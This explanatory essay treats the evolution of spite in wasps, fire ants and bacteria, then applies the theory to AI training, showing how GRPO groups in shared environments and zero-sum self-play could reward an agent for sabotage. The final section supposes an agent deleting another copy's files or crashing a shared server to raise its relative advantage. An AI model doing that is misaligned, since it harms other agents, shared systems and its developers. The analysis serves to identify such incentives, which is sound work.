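Hamilton did not expect spite to matter much in nature because he thought relatedness would be strongly negative only in tiny populations, which tend to go extinct. He called spite the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". Gardner and West argued in *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) that the conditions are easier to meet than Hamilton thought. He was right that spite needs small numbers, but only the number of animals competing with one another has to be small. A species with millions of members may consist of small groups whose young compete mostly among themselves.

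Suppose ten animals that reproduce without sex live in a pond. Four are genetically identical and the other six are unrelated to them. Each would normally have ten young, and the pond has room for 50 adults in the next generation. One of the four gives up five of its young to poison 20 belonging to the unrelated six.

| | Young before | Young after | Surviving adults before | Surviving adults after |
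|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoner | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Its three clones | 30 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| The six victims | 60 | 40 | 30 | 26.7 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50 |

Even with its share of the extra room, the poisoner ends up with fewer surviving offspring, so this is spite. But its clones gain more than it loses. The four together now have 23.3 surviving offspring instead of 20, so a gene for poisoning would spread in this pond.

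Now suppose the young scatter across thousands of ponds before competing. Half of them still survive, because 25 fewer young barely affect competition across so many ponds. The poisoner and its clones have 35 young between them instead of 40, so 17.5 survive instead of 20. The victims lose as many young as before, but strangers elsewhere take nearly all the places this frees.

Gardner gives a formula for cases in between, which he and his colleagues developed for bacteria that poison unrelated strains. If *k* is the proportion of the group that is genetically identical to the actor, and *a* is the proportion of competition that takes place within the group, then

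*R* = −*ak* ÷ (1 − *ak*)

In the pond, *k* is 0.4. If all competition is local, *R* is −0.67, so the poison must destroy more than 1.5 young for each one the poisoner gives up for selection to favour poisoning. If half of the competition is local, it must destroy more than four, and if a quarter is local, more than nine. If none is local, *R* is zero and selection never favours poisoning. The cost in this formula is the number of young the poisoner gives up, before subtracting any benefit from the reduced competition.

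The same local competition that can favour harm works against helping. When an animal helps a nearby relative raise more young, those young compete for the same few places, and many of the young they crowd out are relatives too. If the extra young can spread into a large population, the family can gain at the expense of strangers. In standard models where animals help their neighbours indiscriminately, staying near home makes neighbours more closely related but also makes them compete more, and the two effects cancel exactly.

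The theory also makes a testable prediction. Spite should be rare where an animal has hardly any relatives in its group, because strangers would get most of the benefit, and where everyone in the group is a clone, because there are no less-related rivals to harm. It should be most common between these extremes. A spiteful greenbeard could also get started more easily in small groups. It may be very rare in the species as a whole, but by chance it could be common enough among a few local competitors to pass Hamilton's threshold.

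### Harming everyone in a small population

In the three-party calculation, an animal that harms others at random has no one to whom it is negatively related. Hamilton's own measure gave a different answer, because he compared each animal with the whole population, including the actor itself. An animal's average relatedness to that population must be zero. Since it has a relatedness of one to itself, its relatedness to the others must be slightly negative. For a population of *N*, Gardner gives the calculation as

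(1 ÷ *N*) + ((*N* − 1) ÷ *N*) × *R* = 0

so that *R* is −1/(*N* − 1), the same fraction that gave the value of a rival's loss when success was a share of the total. It is −1 in a population of two, about −0.11 in a population of ten and about −0.01 in a population of a hundred. This suggested that an animal in a population of ten might pay to harm any of the others, however similar they were to one another, provided that the victim lost more than nine times what the actor paid.

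Knowlton and Parker used this idea in 1979 to explain super-territories. If each unit of territory again lowers fertility by 0.05, an owner with one unit has 0.95 young on average. Suppose all the land is occupied and one owner takes a second unit. That owner's fertility falls to 0.90, and another animal is left with no territory and no young. The population stays the same size, so the young compete for as many places as there were parents.

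| Population size | Young produced before | Young produced after | Owner's surviving offspring before | Owner's surviving offspring after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 19 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 38 | 37 | 1 | 0.97 |

Taking the second unit reduces the owner's young by about 5% in every case. In a population of ten, it also makes the other young so much scarcer that the owner still has more surviving offspring than before. In a population of 20, the owner has the same number as before, which is why the model's equilibrium of 1/(*aN*) is one unit there. In a population of 40, taking the second unit leaves the owner with fewer surviving offspring.

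Patel and colleagues found the same equilibrium but classed the behaviour as selfish, and they explained how the disagreement arose. Earlier researchers had counted the lost fertility as a loss to the actor, but the reduced competition facing its young as a benefit through negative relatedness. This made a direct gain look like a gain to relatives. Both methods predict the same territory size because they include the same effects and only classify them differently.

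They also checked whether dividing the population into local groups would change the answer. When some of the young stay at home, an owner is more closely related to its neighbours than to animals in other groups, so its relatedness to the neighbours it harms is never negative. Positive relatedness alone would restrain owners. But young that stay at home also compete with the neighbours' young, so an owner gains more by reducing the number of those rivals. The two effects cancel, and territories evolve to the same size however far the young disperse.

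The same reasoning explains why selfish harm should be most severe where a few animals compete closely. Patel and colleagues give fighting among male fig wasps as a possible example, because the fights become much fiercer when fewer males share a fig. They think the fighting is better described as extreme selfishness than as spite, unless the males turn out to spare their relatives.

### What counts as a cost?

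Boyd suggested in 1982 that local competition should make true spite less likely, because an animal that harms its neighbours benefits from the reduced competition, which makes the harm selfish. Gardner and West replied that negative relatedness already includes this benefit, so it does not make the act selfish. Sixteen years after that reply, West co-authored a paper with Patel that counted the benefit as the actor's own.

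In the pond example, the poisoner gives up five young. If the poison destroys fewer than 7.5 of the victims' young, the poisoner and its clones lose overall, and selection does not favour the act. If it destroys between 7.5 and 45, the group gains but the poisoner itself loses, so the act is spite by either method. If it destroys more than 45, the poisoner has more surviving offspring than it would have had without poisoning, even though it produced half as many young. Under Gardner and West's method, this still counts as harm to a negatively related victim, whereas Patel and colleagues would call it selfish.

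Krupp proposed in 2013 that biologists should classify harm by its primary effects, leaving out what the actor later gains from reduced competition. An owner that takes too much land would then be spiteful, because it lowers its own fertility as well as its neighbour's. This approach has some practical appeal because a field biologist can more easily measure how many young an animal produces than how much competition those young will face. The label also does not change with population size, whereas under Patel and colleagues' method the same second unit of land benefits an owner in a population of ten but harms one in a population of 40.

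Even so, counting the total effect seems better for explaining why the behaviour evolved. One check is to replace the actor's relatives with strangers and see whether selection still favours the harm. The landowner in a population of ten does just as well without relatives, but the poisoner that destroys 20 young does not, because its three clones received the whole benefit. Krupp's method would give both acts the same name, although selection favours them for different reasons and only the poisoning depends on telling relatives from strangers.

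Hamilton's own examples are also consistent with the stricter use of the word "spite". Foster and colleagues list several apparently spiteful acts that he classified as selfish. Male bowerbirds wreck the structures that other males build to attract females, which reduces their competitors' success. The larvae of some mosquitoes kill all the other larvae nearby, without eating them, before pupating. Hamilton explained that a pupa is helpless and the other larvae might have eaten it. The killer gains safety, so the behaviour doesn't require negative relatedness.

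Some later authors defined spite too strictly, as an act that lowers the inclusive fitness of both parties. Inclusive fitness already includes any benefit to the actor's relatives, so selection never favours such an act, and searching for spite under that definition would be pointless.

Game theorists often use "spite" more broadly than Patel and colleagues do. Morgan and Steiglitz, whose 2003 summary Karev quotes, define it as a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. They observed that standard models of selection rule out spite because those models compare each strategy with the whole population. In their own model, selection depends on the outcome of each local encounter. In a general version of it, a player's success is its own payoff minus a fraction β of its opponent's. An act that lowers the actor's payoff by 1 and the opponent's by 3 can then spread from rarity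 if β is more than one-third. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025), partly inspired by Hamilton's spite, analyses strategies for beating a rival rather than earning the most. Neither approach needs the players to have relatives, so Patel and colleagues' accounting would class the harm as selfish, as it does for Schaffer's "spiteful" mutants.

### Does spite fade as populations grow?

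The value −1/(*N* − 1) shrinks quickly towards zero as *N* grows, so the advantage of harming others at random should nearly vanish in a large population. Recent simulations show that this is not true of harm that animals can aim at outsiders.

Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The simulated players took both roles, each offering either 10% or 50% of the money and demanding at least 10% or 50% when receiving an offer. The researchers called a player spiteful if it offered 10% but demanded at least 50%, since this often leaves both sides with nothing. Some players were also prejudiced, which meant they offered more and demanded less when they met another prejudiced player, and did the reverse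 with unprejudiced ones, as far as the limits of 10% and 50% allowed.

When prejudiced players adjusted their offers and demands by 15 percentage points, spiteful players became rarer as the population grew from 10 to 100. When they adjusted by 25 points, spiteful players became more common as the population grew, and made up about half of the largest population when selection was strong. The effect reverses at 20 points, where two prejudiced spiteful players' offers begin to meet each other's demands. With an adjustment of 15 points, they each offer 25% and demand 35%, so they cannot agree. With 25 points, they offer 35% and demand 25%, so they can trade with each other while still making low offers to outsiders. Prejudice works much like a greenbeard here, because it is both the mark that players recognise and the reason they treat others differently.

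Even the decline at 15 points is weak support for Hamilton's formula. Two of the eight possible types of player are spiteful, so chance alone would keep them at about 25% of the population. The researchers explain that mutation and luck have more influence in small populations, which keeps unsuccessful types from disappearing. As the population grows, selection has more effect and removes any strategy that does badly, whether or not it harms anyone.

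The result at 25 points has an exception. In a second model, which followed the population through a long series of rare mutations, spite again became more common in larger populations when selection was moderate, but it became less common in the largest population when selection was very strong. Some other strategies do as well against spiteful players as spiteful players do against each other, which makes it easier for mutants to replace spiteful players in a large population.

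*Stochastic ultimatum game*, a later paper by Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026), models a player who owns a resource, such as a stock of food that regrows, and bargains repeatedly with another player over how to divide each harvest. An agreement depletes the resource, while a refusal leaves it alone. When the resource grew back slowly, spiteful refusals were common while it was depleted, and fair agreements often followed once it had recovered. Population size again mattered mainly through chance, which largely hid the effect of the players' payoffs in small populations. In large populations, spite became more common as further rounds became more likely, but declined slightly when they were almost certain.

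But a refusal in this game can benefit both players. Suppose a full harvest is worth 1 and a depleted one less than half as much. Two players who split the harvest equally every round keep the resource depleted and get less than 0.25 each per round. If they instead refuse whenever it is depleted, it recovers, and they split a full harvest in the next round, for an average of 0.25 each per round. Because both gain over the whole interaction, biologists who count lifetime effects would call the refusal mutual benefit rather than spite.

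## Where has spite been found in nature?

If the theory is right, spite should occur where organisms can tell close kin from others and compete with both in a small space. Biologists have found few convincing cases. In 2026, Patra and colleagues listed parasitic wasps, red fire ants and certain bacteria, much the same non-human examples that biologists were discussing almost twenty years earlier.

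### Wasp larvae that never grow up

*Copidosoma floridanum* is a wasp about a millimetre long that lays its eggs in the eggs of a moth. Each wasp egg divides into more than a thousand genetically identical embryos, which develop inside the moth's caterpillar. Most of them eat the caterpillar and emerge as adults. A few dozen become soldiers, which have long bodies and large jaws and attack other larvae in the same caterpillar. Soldiers never reproduce, and they die after their siblings eat the caterpillar.

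A mother often lays one female and one male egg in the same host. Nearly all the soldiers are female, and they kill so many of their brothers that sometimes only 10% of the emerging wasps are male.

To find out how soldiers choose their victims, biologists injected a second mass of about 500 embryos, marked with fluorescent dye, into caterpillars that already contained a female clone. A day later, they checked the soldiers' guts for dye. They also starved some of the caterpillars, which reduced the average number of adult wasps a host could support from 1,206 to 485.

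| Embryos injected | Attack rate, fed caterpillars | Attack rate, starved caterpillars |
|---|---|---|
| Full sisters | 18% | 12% |
| Brothers | 52% | 50% |
| Unrelated females | 76% | 80% |
| Unrelated males | 77% | 76% |

Soldiers attacked strangers far more often than sisters, and starvation made no difference. This doesn't contradict the idea that local competition favours spite, which depends on who competes with whom rather than on how hungry they are. Whether the caterpillar was starved or fed, the embryos competed only with others in the same host.

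Why soldiers spare their sisters is more puzzling. These sisters come from a different egg, so they are less genetically similar to a soldier than her own clonemates are. If all the food freed by killing them went to her clone, selection would favour killing them too. Soldiers may spare them because sisters are hard to tell from clonemates. Soldiers recognise kin by a membrane around each embryo, and when researchers removed it, attacks no longer depended on relatedness.

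A later experiment, reported in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (Dunn, Dunn and colleagues, 2014), gave the opposite result. The researchers mated females with males of either their own strain or another, which varied how closely brothers and sisters were related. In 244 trials, they then put a single soldier in a dish with embryos of the opposite sex. Soldiers of both sexes attacked closer relatives more often.

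Dunn and colleagues suggest that they may have used the wrong soldiers. They used soldiers that develop late, which are better suited to fighting other species, whereas those that develop early mainly attack their own. But the earlier researchers also tested soldiers in dishes, taken from caterpillars at the same stage, and those soldiers mostly spared their sisters, so age can't easily explain the disagreement. The 2014 result is a good reason to doubt that aggression rises steadily as relatedness falls, but the study compared only brothers and sisters, so it does not overturn the large difference between sisters and strangers.

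### Why a sister would kill her brothers

*Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps* (Gardner, Hardy and colleagues, 2007) models who gains from the killing. In the model, if all the males leave to mate elsewhere, a female larva's genes do best when 20% of the emerging wasps are male, her mother's when 50% are, and her brothers' when 67% are. If all mating takes place among siblings, this conflict over the sex ratio disappears, because a few males are enough to fertilise all their sisters.

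The model also predicts that most soldiers should be male if they mainly defend the brood against other species, but female if they mainly fight over the sex ratio. Most are female, which supports the second explanation, though soldiers also seem to defend the brood. The New York Times (2007) reported that Michael Strand, one of the biologists who study these wasps, expected both explanations to be true.

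Suppose that males mate elsewhere and half the brood is male. If a cloned sister is worth 1 to a soldier, a brother is worth 0.25 and the average larva in the host is worth 0.625. A soldier who gives up her own reproduction and kills three brothers loses 1 + (3 × 0.25), or 1.75. If the others in the host get all the food this frees, four more of them can grow up, which is worth 4 × 0.625, or 2.5. Selection then favours a soldier who kills more than one brother. If only half of the food stays in the host, she has to kill more than 11.

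### One act, two descriptions

The same sum can make the soldier look spiteful or altruistic. Gardner and colleagues show that the difference depends only on the reference point for relatedness:

- **Spite.** Measured against the average competitor in the host, the soldier's relatedness to her brothers is (0.25 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or −1. She gives up one unit of reproduction, so her victims must lose more than one.
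- **Altruism.** Measured against her brothers, her relatedness to the average larva that benefits is (0.625 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.5. She gives up one unit, so the beneficiaries must gain more than two. They gain one place for each brother she kills and one for the place she gives up herself.

Both versions require her to kill more than one brother, and no experiment could tell them apart. Laurent Lehmann and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that spite can be rewritten as altruism in this way. *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms* (2022) makes the same point about bacteria, noting that producing a toxin is cooperation with respect to the producer's clonemates.

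This objection is mathematically correct, but the same method would turn ordinary helping into spite, since feeding a sister's chicks also leaves more competition for strangers' chicks. Gardner and colleagues prefer to classify an act by its effect on the animals it involves most directly, which for a soldier are the brothers she bites. They also argue that spite and helping evolve under different conditions. For example, local competition favours only harming, and harming peaks at intermediate relatedness within a group, while helping usually increases steadily with relatedness.

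As an individual, the soldier can't be acting selfishly, because she never has offspring. However, one could treat the whole clone as a single individual, since its members are genetically identical. The soldiers would then be more like its claws, and killing brothers would be selfish harm by the clone. With about 50 soldiers and 1,200 surviving adults, the clone gives up only about 4% of its potential members.

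*Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* (2019) compares the dead males to cells that a body sacrifices. In its model, the killing benefits the victims' genes as well as the killers', because the few surviving males, which are clones of the victims, reproduce better. Both sexes do best in the model when soldiers kill about 94–98% of the males, which agrees quite well with field data. If that is right, there is much less conflict than the 20% and 67% figures suggest, probably because many brothers would otherwise compete for the same mates. The killing is still spite if each larva is counted separately, because a dead male has lost his own chance to reproduce.

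### Fire ants that kill queens

Red fire ants (*Solenopsis invicta*) often live in colonies with many egg-laying queens. Every queen has two copies of a gene called *Gp-9*, which comes in two variants, *B* and *b*. In the multi-queen colonies of Georgia, USA, all the egg-laying queens have one of each. Females with two copies of *b* die young. *Selfish genes* (Keller and Ross, 1998) reports what happens to queens with two copies of *B*.

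Researchers took young queens from 37 colonies and kept each one with a few workers and no other queen for three days, so that she began to mature. They then returned each queen to her own colony and watched for five minutes.

| Queen's variants | Attacks on queens 7–10 days old | Attacks on queens 11–14 days old |
|---|---|---|
| *BB* | 61% of 90 | 91% of 11 |
| *Bb* | 0% of 275 | 0% of 327 |
| *bb* | 0% of 5 | 0% of 11 |

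When the researchers let attacks continue, the queen died within 15 minutes in all 50 cases. Workers seem to recognise *BB* queens by smell. Other workers killed four of the ten workers that the researchers had rubbed against *BB* queens, but none of the ten that had touched *Bb* queens.

The attackers tended to carry *b* themselves. Of the workers around a *BB* queen under attack, 79% had at least one copy of *b*, compared with 66% of those near a *Bb* queen that was not under attack. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers could not separate attackers from bystanders in the tight clusters the ants formed. Workers with *b* were no more likely than others to attack ants of another species, so they are not simply more aggressive.

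This looks like the spiteful greenbeard that Hamilton imagined, with smell as the mark. *Bb* queens benefit because, as Keller and Ross explain, the number of workers, rather than the number of queens, mostly limits what a colony can produce, so removing one queen leaves more for the others. The *b* variant would probably have replaced *B* long ago if females with two copies of *b* survived. Ants from single-queen colonies, which have only *B*, also keep reintroducing *B*.

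The weak point in calling this spite is the lack of harm to the killer's own reproduction. Killing a queen takes time and energy, and a worker that picks up the queen's smell risks dying, but fire ant workers can't reproduce, so the
 killing doesn't reduce the worker's lifetime number of offspring. This also explains how the gene could get started, because the threshold frequency that Hamilton calculated for a spiteful greenbeard falls to zero when the actor loses no offspring.

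The gain from the attacks goes to carriers of one stretch of DNA, whoever they are. Selfish harm is not a good description either, because the worker gains no offspring. Altruism towards relatives doesn't quite fit, because the workers attacked queens from their own colony, which might well be close relatives. *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta* (2024) discusses such greenbeards as selfish genetic elements, which spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. Its title also refers to biased transmission in males, so killing queens may not be the only thing that affects how common the variant is.

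### Bacteria that burst

Almost all bacteria make bacteriocins, toxins that kill closely related strains but leave the producer's clonemates unharmed. In many species a cell has to burst to release them. A cell that bursts can't gain anything later, so this is the simplest case of an actor reducing its own fitness. The dead cell's clonemates can gain the food and space the victims leave behind.

Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested when making a toxin benefits the bacteria that produce it. They first modelled a population in which each local group starts from two randomly chosen cells. Suppose making the toxin slows a producer's growth by 1%, and it slows a sensitive strain's growth by 10%. Their formula gives the producers the following advantage or disadvantage.

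| Producers in the whole population | All competition within the group | All competition across the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.5% | −0.9% |
| 10% | +4.1% | 0% |
| 50% | +2.3% | +2.0% |

When toxin-producing cells are rare, they can spread only if competition is local. Once they are common, they gain even if competition is population-wide, because many of the cells that benefit elsewhere are also producers. If a single cell founds each group, producers never gain, because their toxin never reaches a sensitive cell.

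The experiment used a strain that makes a toxin called pyocin S2 and a strain that the toxin kills. Each population had six tubes. In some populations, each tube held a single strain, so relatedness was high. In others, each tube held both strains, so relatedness was intermediate. The researchers made competition local by having every tube contribute the same number of colonies to the next generation. They made it more global by mixing the contents of all the tubes first, so that a tube with more bacteria contributed more colonies.

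Toxin producers did better with local competition and with intermediate relatedness, as the model predicted. This was a demanding test because half of the bacteria were producers at the start, which is close to the proportion at which the scale of competition matters least in the model. The result also counts against the objection that spite is only altruism renamed, because other experiments had shown that these same conditions work against indiscriminate helping.

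It is not certain that releasing the toxin harms the cell that produces it. Only a few cells release toxin at any one time, and Inglis and colleagues say it is unclear whether they have to burst to release this kind. If a producer survives, it might share in the food it frees, so the act could be selfish. The experiment measured the success of the whole strain, which includes both the cells that released toxin and those that benefited.

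### From the soil to the caterpillar

*Xenorhabdus* bacteria live in tiny soil worms that infect insects. The worms release the bacteria inside the insect, which dies within days, and the worms and bacteria then feed on the body. Several worms may enter the same insect, so different strains of the bacteria can meet there.

Hawlena, Bashey and colleagues (2010), in *Spiteful Interactions in a Natural Population of the Bacterium Xenorhabdus bovienii*, collected 36 colonies from two soil samples four metres apart and tested them against each other 1,260 times. Toxins from one sample stopped the growth of bacteria from the other in all 648 tests between samples, but never inhibited bacteria from the same sample. The colonies within each sample were almost identical, so the tests in effect compared two strains and provide less evidence than 648 independent tests would. The researchers then added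 a third sample and again found inhibition only between samples.

*The Evolution of Spite* (Hawlena, Bashey and Lively, 2010) reports a larger survey of two species on a hillside. Its 1,030 tests found 296 inhibitions, all between colonies from places at least a metre apart. Colonies from more distant places were also less related. This pattern would be expected if each strain holds a small patch and meets others at the edges. But inhibition was even more common between colonies more than 60 metres apart, although the worms travel only a few metres. Selection can hardly have favoured an ability to kill strains the bacteria never meet, so some of this ability may be a by-product. The researchers also used a chemical to make the bacteria produce toxins, so the tests showed which toxins they could make but not when they use them.

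Bashey, Young and colleagues (2012), in *Spiteful interactions between sympatric natural isolates of Xenorhabdus bovienii benefit kin*, tested whether the toxins help the bacteria compete inside live caterpillars. They paired one sensitive strain with each of four rivals from the same hillside, two of which could inhibit it. The two inhibitors grew much better relative to the sensitive strain than the other two. They had no such advantage when they infected a caterpillar alone, or when they faced a strain that resisted their toxins. Caterpillars with a sensitive strain and an inhibitor also died at half the usual rate or less, probably because bacteria that kill each other are slower to kill their host.

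These strains differed in more than their toxins, so something else might have helped the inhibitors. *Genomic diversification and tailocin-mediated competition in animal-associated Xenorhabdus bacteria* (2026) reports that two strains of a related species could no longer kill their rivals after researchers deleted one toxin gene from them. Putting a gene back restored the killing or changed which strains it affected. This makes it more likely that the toxin does the harm, though biologists still only assume that *Xenorhabdus* cells burst to release it.

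### Why confirmed cases are few

To confirm a case of spite, a biologist has to measure its effects over whole lifetimes and work out who benefits. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) calls examples extraordinarily rare, partly because it is hard to rule out a later benefit to the actor. For example, a male lion that kills cubs would look spiteful to an observer who didn't see him later mate with their mother. Examples may also be rare because harming others is probably seldom the best way to help relatives.

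The wasps, ants and bacteria avoid the first problem because a soldier, a worker or a burst cell can't reproduce later. They also direct harm at the right victims, using a membrane, a smell, or a toxin to which clonemates are immune. In *Similar weapons play different roles in bacterial competition*, Booth, Sharp and Foster (2026) found that one uncommon toxin was typically as effective against other *Pseudomonas* strains as several toxins together, presumably because few rivals are immune to it. All three groups compete in a small space, such as a caterpillar or an ant colony, where relatives can use what the victims leave.

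The proposed cases of spite differ in how much the actor gives up. Hamilton distinguished "weak" spite, in which the actor gives up little, from "strong" spite, in which it gives up a lot. The fire ants are a weak case at best, because the workers had no reproduction to lose. A wasp embryo that becomes a soldier gives up a good chance of becoming an adult, so the wasps are the best candidate for strong spite in an animal. Bacteria that burst are probably another strong case, and a far more common one. In both cases, the clone loses very little when one member gives up all further reproduction.

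Spite may not always require recognising kin. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024) describes a model in which individuals damage the environment for whoever comes after them, even though they do themselves some harm by it. In the model, this behaviour can evolve even in local groups of 50. If it occurs in nature, biologists who look only for selective attacks will miss it, because the harm appears after the individual responsible has died.

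## Which ways of training AI agents pay them for a rival's failure?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to take those actions, even ones its developers never meant to encourage.

AI agents have an incentive to harm one another when the trainer scores each agent against others and an agent's actions can change those others' scores. Wasp larvae sharing a caterpillar have an incentive to harm one another under much the same conditions.

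| Method | Does the trainer compare the agents? | Can they affect each other's scores? | Does harming a rival pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model do the same task separately | Yes | No | No |
| Copies of a model do the same task in one environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents work as a team and share one score | No | Yes | No |
| Two agents play a game that one wins and the other loses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
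| The best agents in a population replace the worst | Yes | Only if they meet | Only if they meet |
| Developers keep the model that tops a leaderboard | Yes | Only if they meet | Only if they meet |

An agent may also harm another when its reward doesn't depend on a comparison between them, for instance to take over computing time the other was using. This test doesn't detect gains from freed resources.

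### Many answers to one question

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A training algorithm needs some idea of what score to expect, so that it can tell good attempts from bad ones. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict the score, which took a lot of memory because the second model was about as large as the first. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*) and uses the group's average score as the expectation. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

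advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes dividing by it as optional, though standard GRPO does it. The algorithm makes every step of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model answers a question four times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 1.7. If three are right, each gets about 0.6. A copy that answers correctly therefore gets a larger advantage when the other copies fail. But each copy works alone and can't affect the others' scores, so it can raise its advantage only by answering better.

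Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, proved a version of this for right-or-wrong scores. They showed that GRPO in effect raises a quantity that increases whenever the chance of a correct answer does, so the comparison adds no separate goal of beating the other copies. Their proof assumes that each answer is independent of the others' scores, so it would not cover copies that can interfere with each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, state more generally that a trainer can subtract any number from an agent's score without biasing the training, as long as the agent's own actions don't affect that number.

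GRPO and its variants remain in wide use. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (November 2026) still starts from GRPO. *SAPO* (2026) reports that recent training methods for agents that carry out multi-step tasks often follow GRPO's pattern.

### Two copies in one environment

Suppose two copies do the same task on a shared computer. If they leave each other alone, both score 1, which is also the average, so both advantages are zero. (*Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation in the formula, which avoids dividing by zero when the scores are equal.) If one copy deletes the other's files, and still scores 1 while the other scores 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The first copy's advantage is then +1 and its victim's is −1.

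The deletion lowers the total score from 2 to 1, yet the algorithm makes the first copy's actions, including the deletion, more likely. It also makes the victim's actions less likely, although the victim did nothing wrong. Only the run with the deletion changes the model, because the algorithm makes no update when both copies succeed.

The following figures assume that every copy would otherwise score 1.

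| Copies in the group | What one copy does | Its score | Its advantage | Group's total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Does only its own task | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Ruins the other's work | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ruins the other's work and most of its own | 0.1 | +1 | 0.1 |
| 64 | Ruins one other copy's work | 1 | +0.13 | 63 |
| 64 | Ruins every other copy's work | 1 | +7.9 | 1 |

In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher scorer an advantage of +1, however small its lead. A copy can therefore give up 90% of its own score to ruin the other's work and still get the full +1, as long as it finishes ahead.

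A group of 64 gives better protection against attacks on a single rival. The attacker's advantage is only 0.13, and the 62 bystanders get the same advantage. If the attack lowers the attacker's own score by more than 1/63 of a point, that score falls below the average and the algorithm discourages the attack. This threshold is the same 1/(*N* − 1) that set the value of a rival's lost offspring. But a copy that finishes its own task and then crashes a server that all the others need gets an advantage of almost 8.

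Copies can also harm each other without sabotage, as the two firms did when each tried to maximise its lead over the other. Before the division, a copy's advantage is proportional to its own score minus the average of the others' scores, which is the same lead. If a copy in that market raised its output from 4 to 6, its profit would fall by a quarter, but GRPO would give it an advantage of +1.

The biological comparison is imperfect because the two copies are the same model. Hamilton would have treated them as clones, and neither could spread its genes by harming the other. But GRPO makes tendencies within the model more or less common. One copy happened to try deleting files and the other did not, and the algorithm strengthens whatever tendency produced the deletion, so both copies are more likely to try it next time.

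### How often do the copies meet?

Nobody appears to have counted how many training runs put agents in a shared environment and then compare their scores. Published descriptions of GRPO mostly suggest that each attempt runs in its own copy of the environment. *TAPO* (2026), for example, describes a group of attempts at the same task, all starting from identical states.

Attempts that start from the same state can still interfere with each other. If 64 copies of an agent share a live website, database or limited supply of computing time, one copy can slow down or spoil the others' work. A developer could then unintentionally create an incentive for sabotage.

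Other methods have agents interact without comparing them with one another. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents by running a whole team several times on the same task. Each run gets one score, the algorithm compares the runs' scores, and every agent in a run gets that run's advantage. An agent that ruins a teammate's work therefore lowers its own advantage. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which also trains teams, compares several responses that one agent could give at the same point in the work, on the grounds that a comparison is fair only if the responses answer an identical prompt.

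*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that sharing an environment is enough to make agents hostile. In its experiments, agents trained with varied partners became more cooperative in games where both sides could gain. This happened partly because they extorted each other, so cooperation did not depend on goodwill.

Some trainers build the comparison into the reward itself. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking*, made agents compete by replacing each agent's reward with

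(1 − α) × own reward − α × average reward of the others

If α is 0, the agent's reward depends only on its own results. If α is 0.5, a point lost by one of its *N* − 1 rivals is worth 1/(*N* − 1) as much to the agent as a point it gains itself. With five agents and α at 0.8, a rival's lost point is worth as much as the agent's own gained point, so a larger group no longer makes harming a rival unattractive.

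### Games that someone has to lose

In *self-play*, a model learns a game by playing against copies of itself. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, learned partly this way. If the game is zero-sum, the model is rewarded as much for a rival's failure as for its own success.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on three games in which the two players' rewards sum to zero: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. This raised one small model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training contained no material from those tests. *Stratagem* (2026) also trained language models on zero-sum games.

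Li and colleagues scaled up the approach by having a language model write new games, which gave them 336 variants in 29 families. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and both get 0 for a draw. Since the same model plays both sides, its average reward is always zero, so they train one side at a time and treat its opponent's moves as fixed. Most of their small model's improvement came before it competed for a reward of its own. Its average on 13 tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after it learned from games played by a larger model, and then to 64.9% after self-play.

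Players in these games mostly do their opponents no harm beyond the lost game, as when one blocks a row of noughts or wins a hand of poker. The games also limit what a player can do. In Li and colleagues' system, fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each side can see, so a player can't win by crashing its opponent.

The negotiation games are more worrying. Each player knows only how much it values the goods, not how much the other does, and players who value goods differently can often both gain from a trade. But when only winning counts, a deal that benefits both equally is worth no more to either player than no deal. A model that learned to negotiate this way would get no practice at finding agreements that leave both sides better off.

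Whether agents compete can depend on the scoring alone. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents to play Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. With the usual scoring, the agent that got the ball past its opponent received +1 and the other −1, and both learned to score quickly. The researchers also trained agents with the same game and learning algorithm, but with both agents losing a point whenever either missed the ball. These agents learned to keep the ball in play, sometimes by hitting it horizontally along the top edge of the screen, and they delayed serving because they could only lose points in a new rally.

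### Populations and leaderboards

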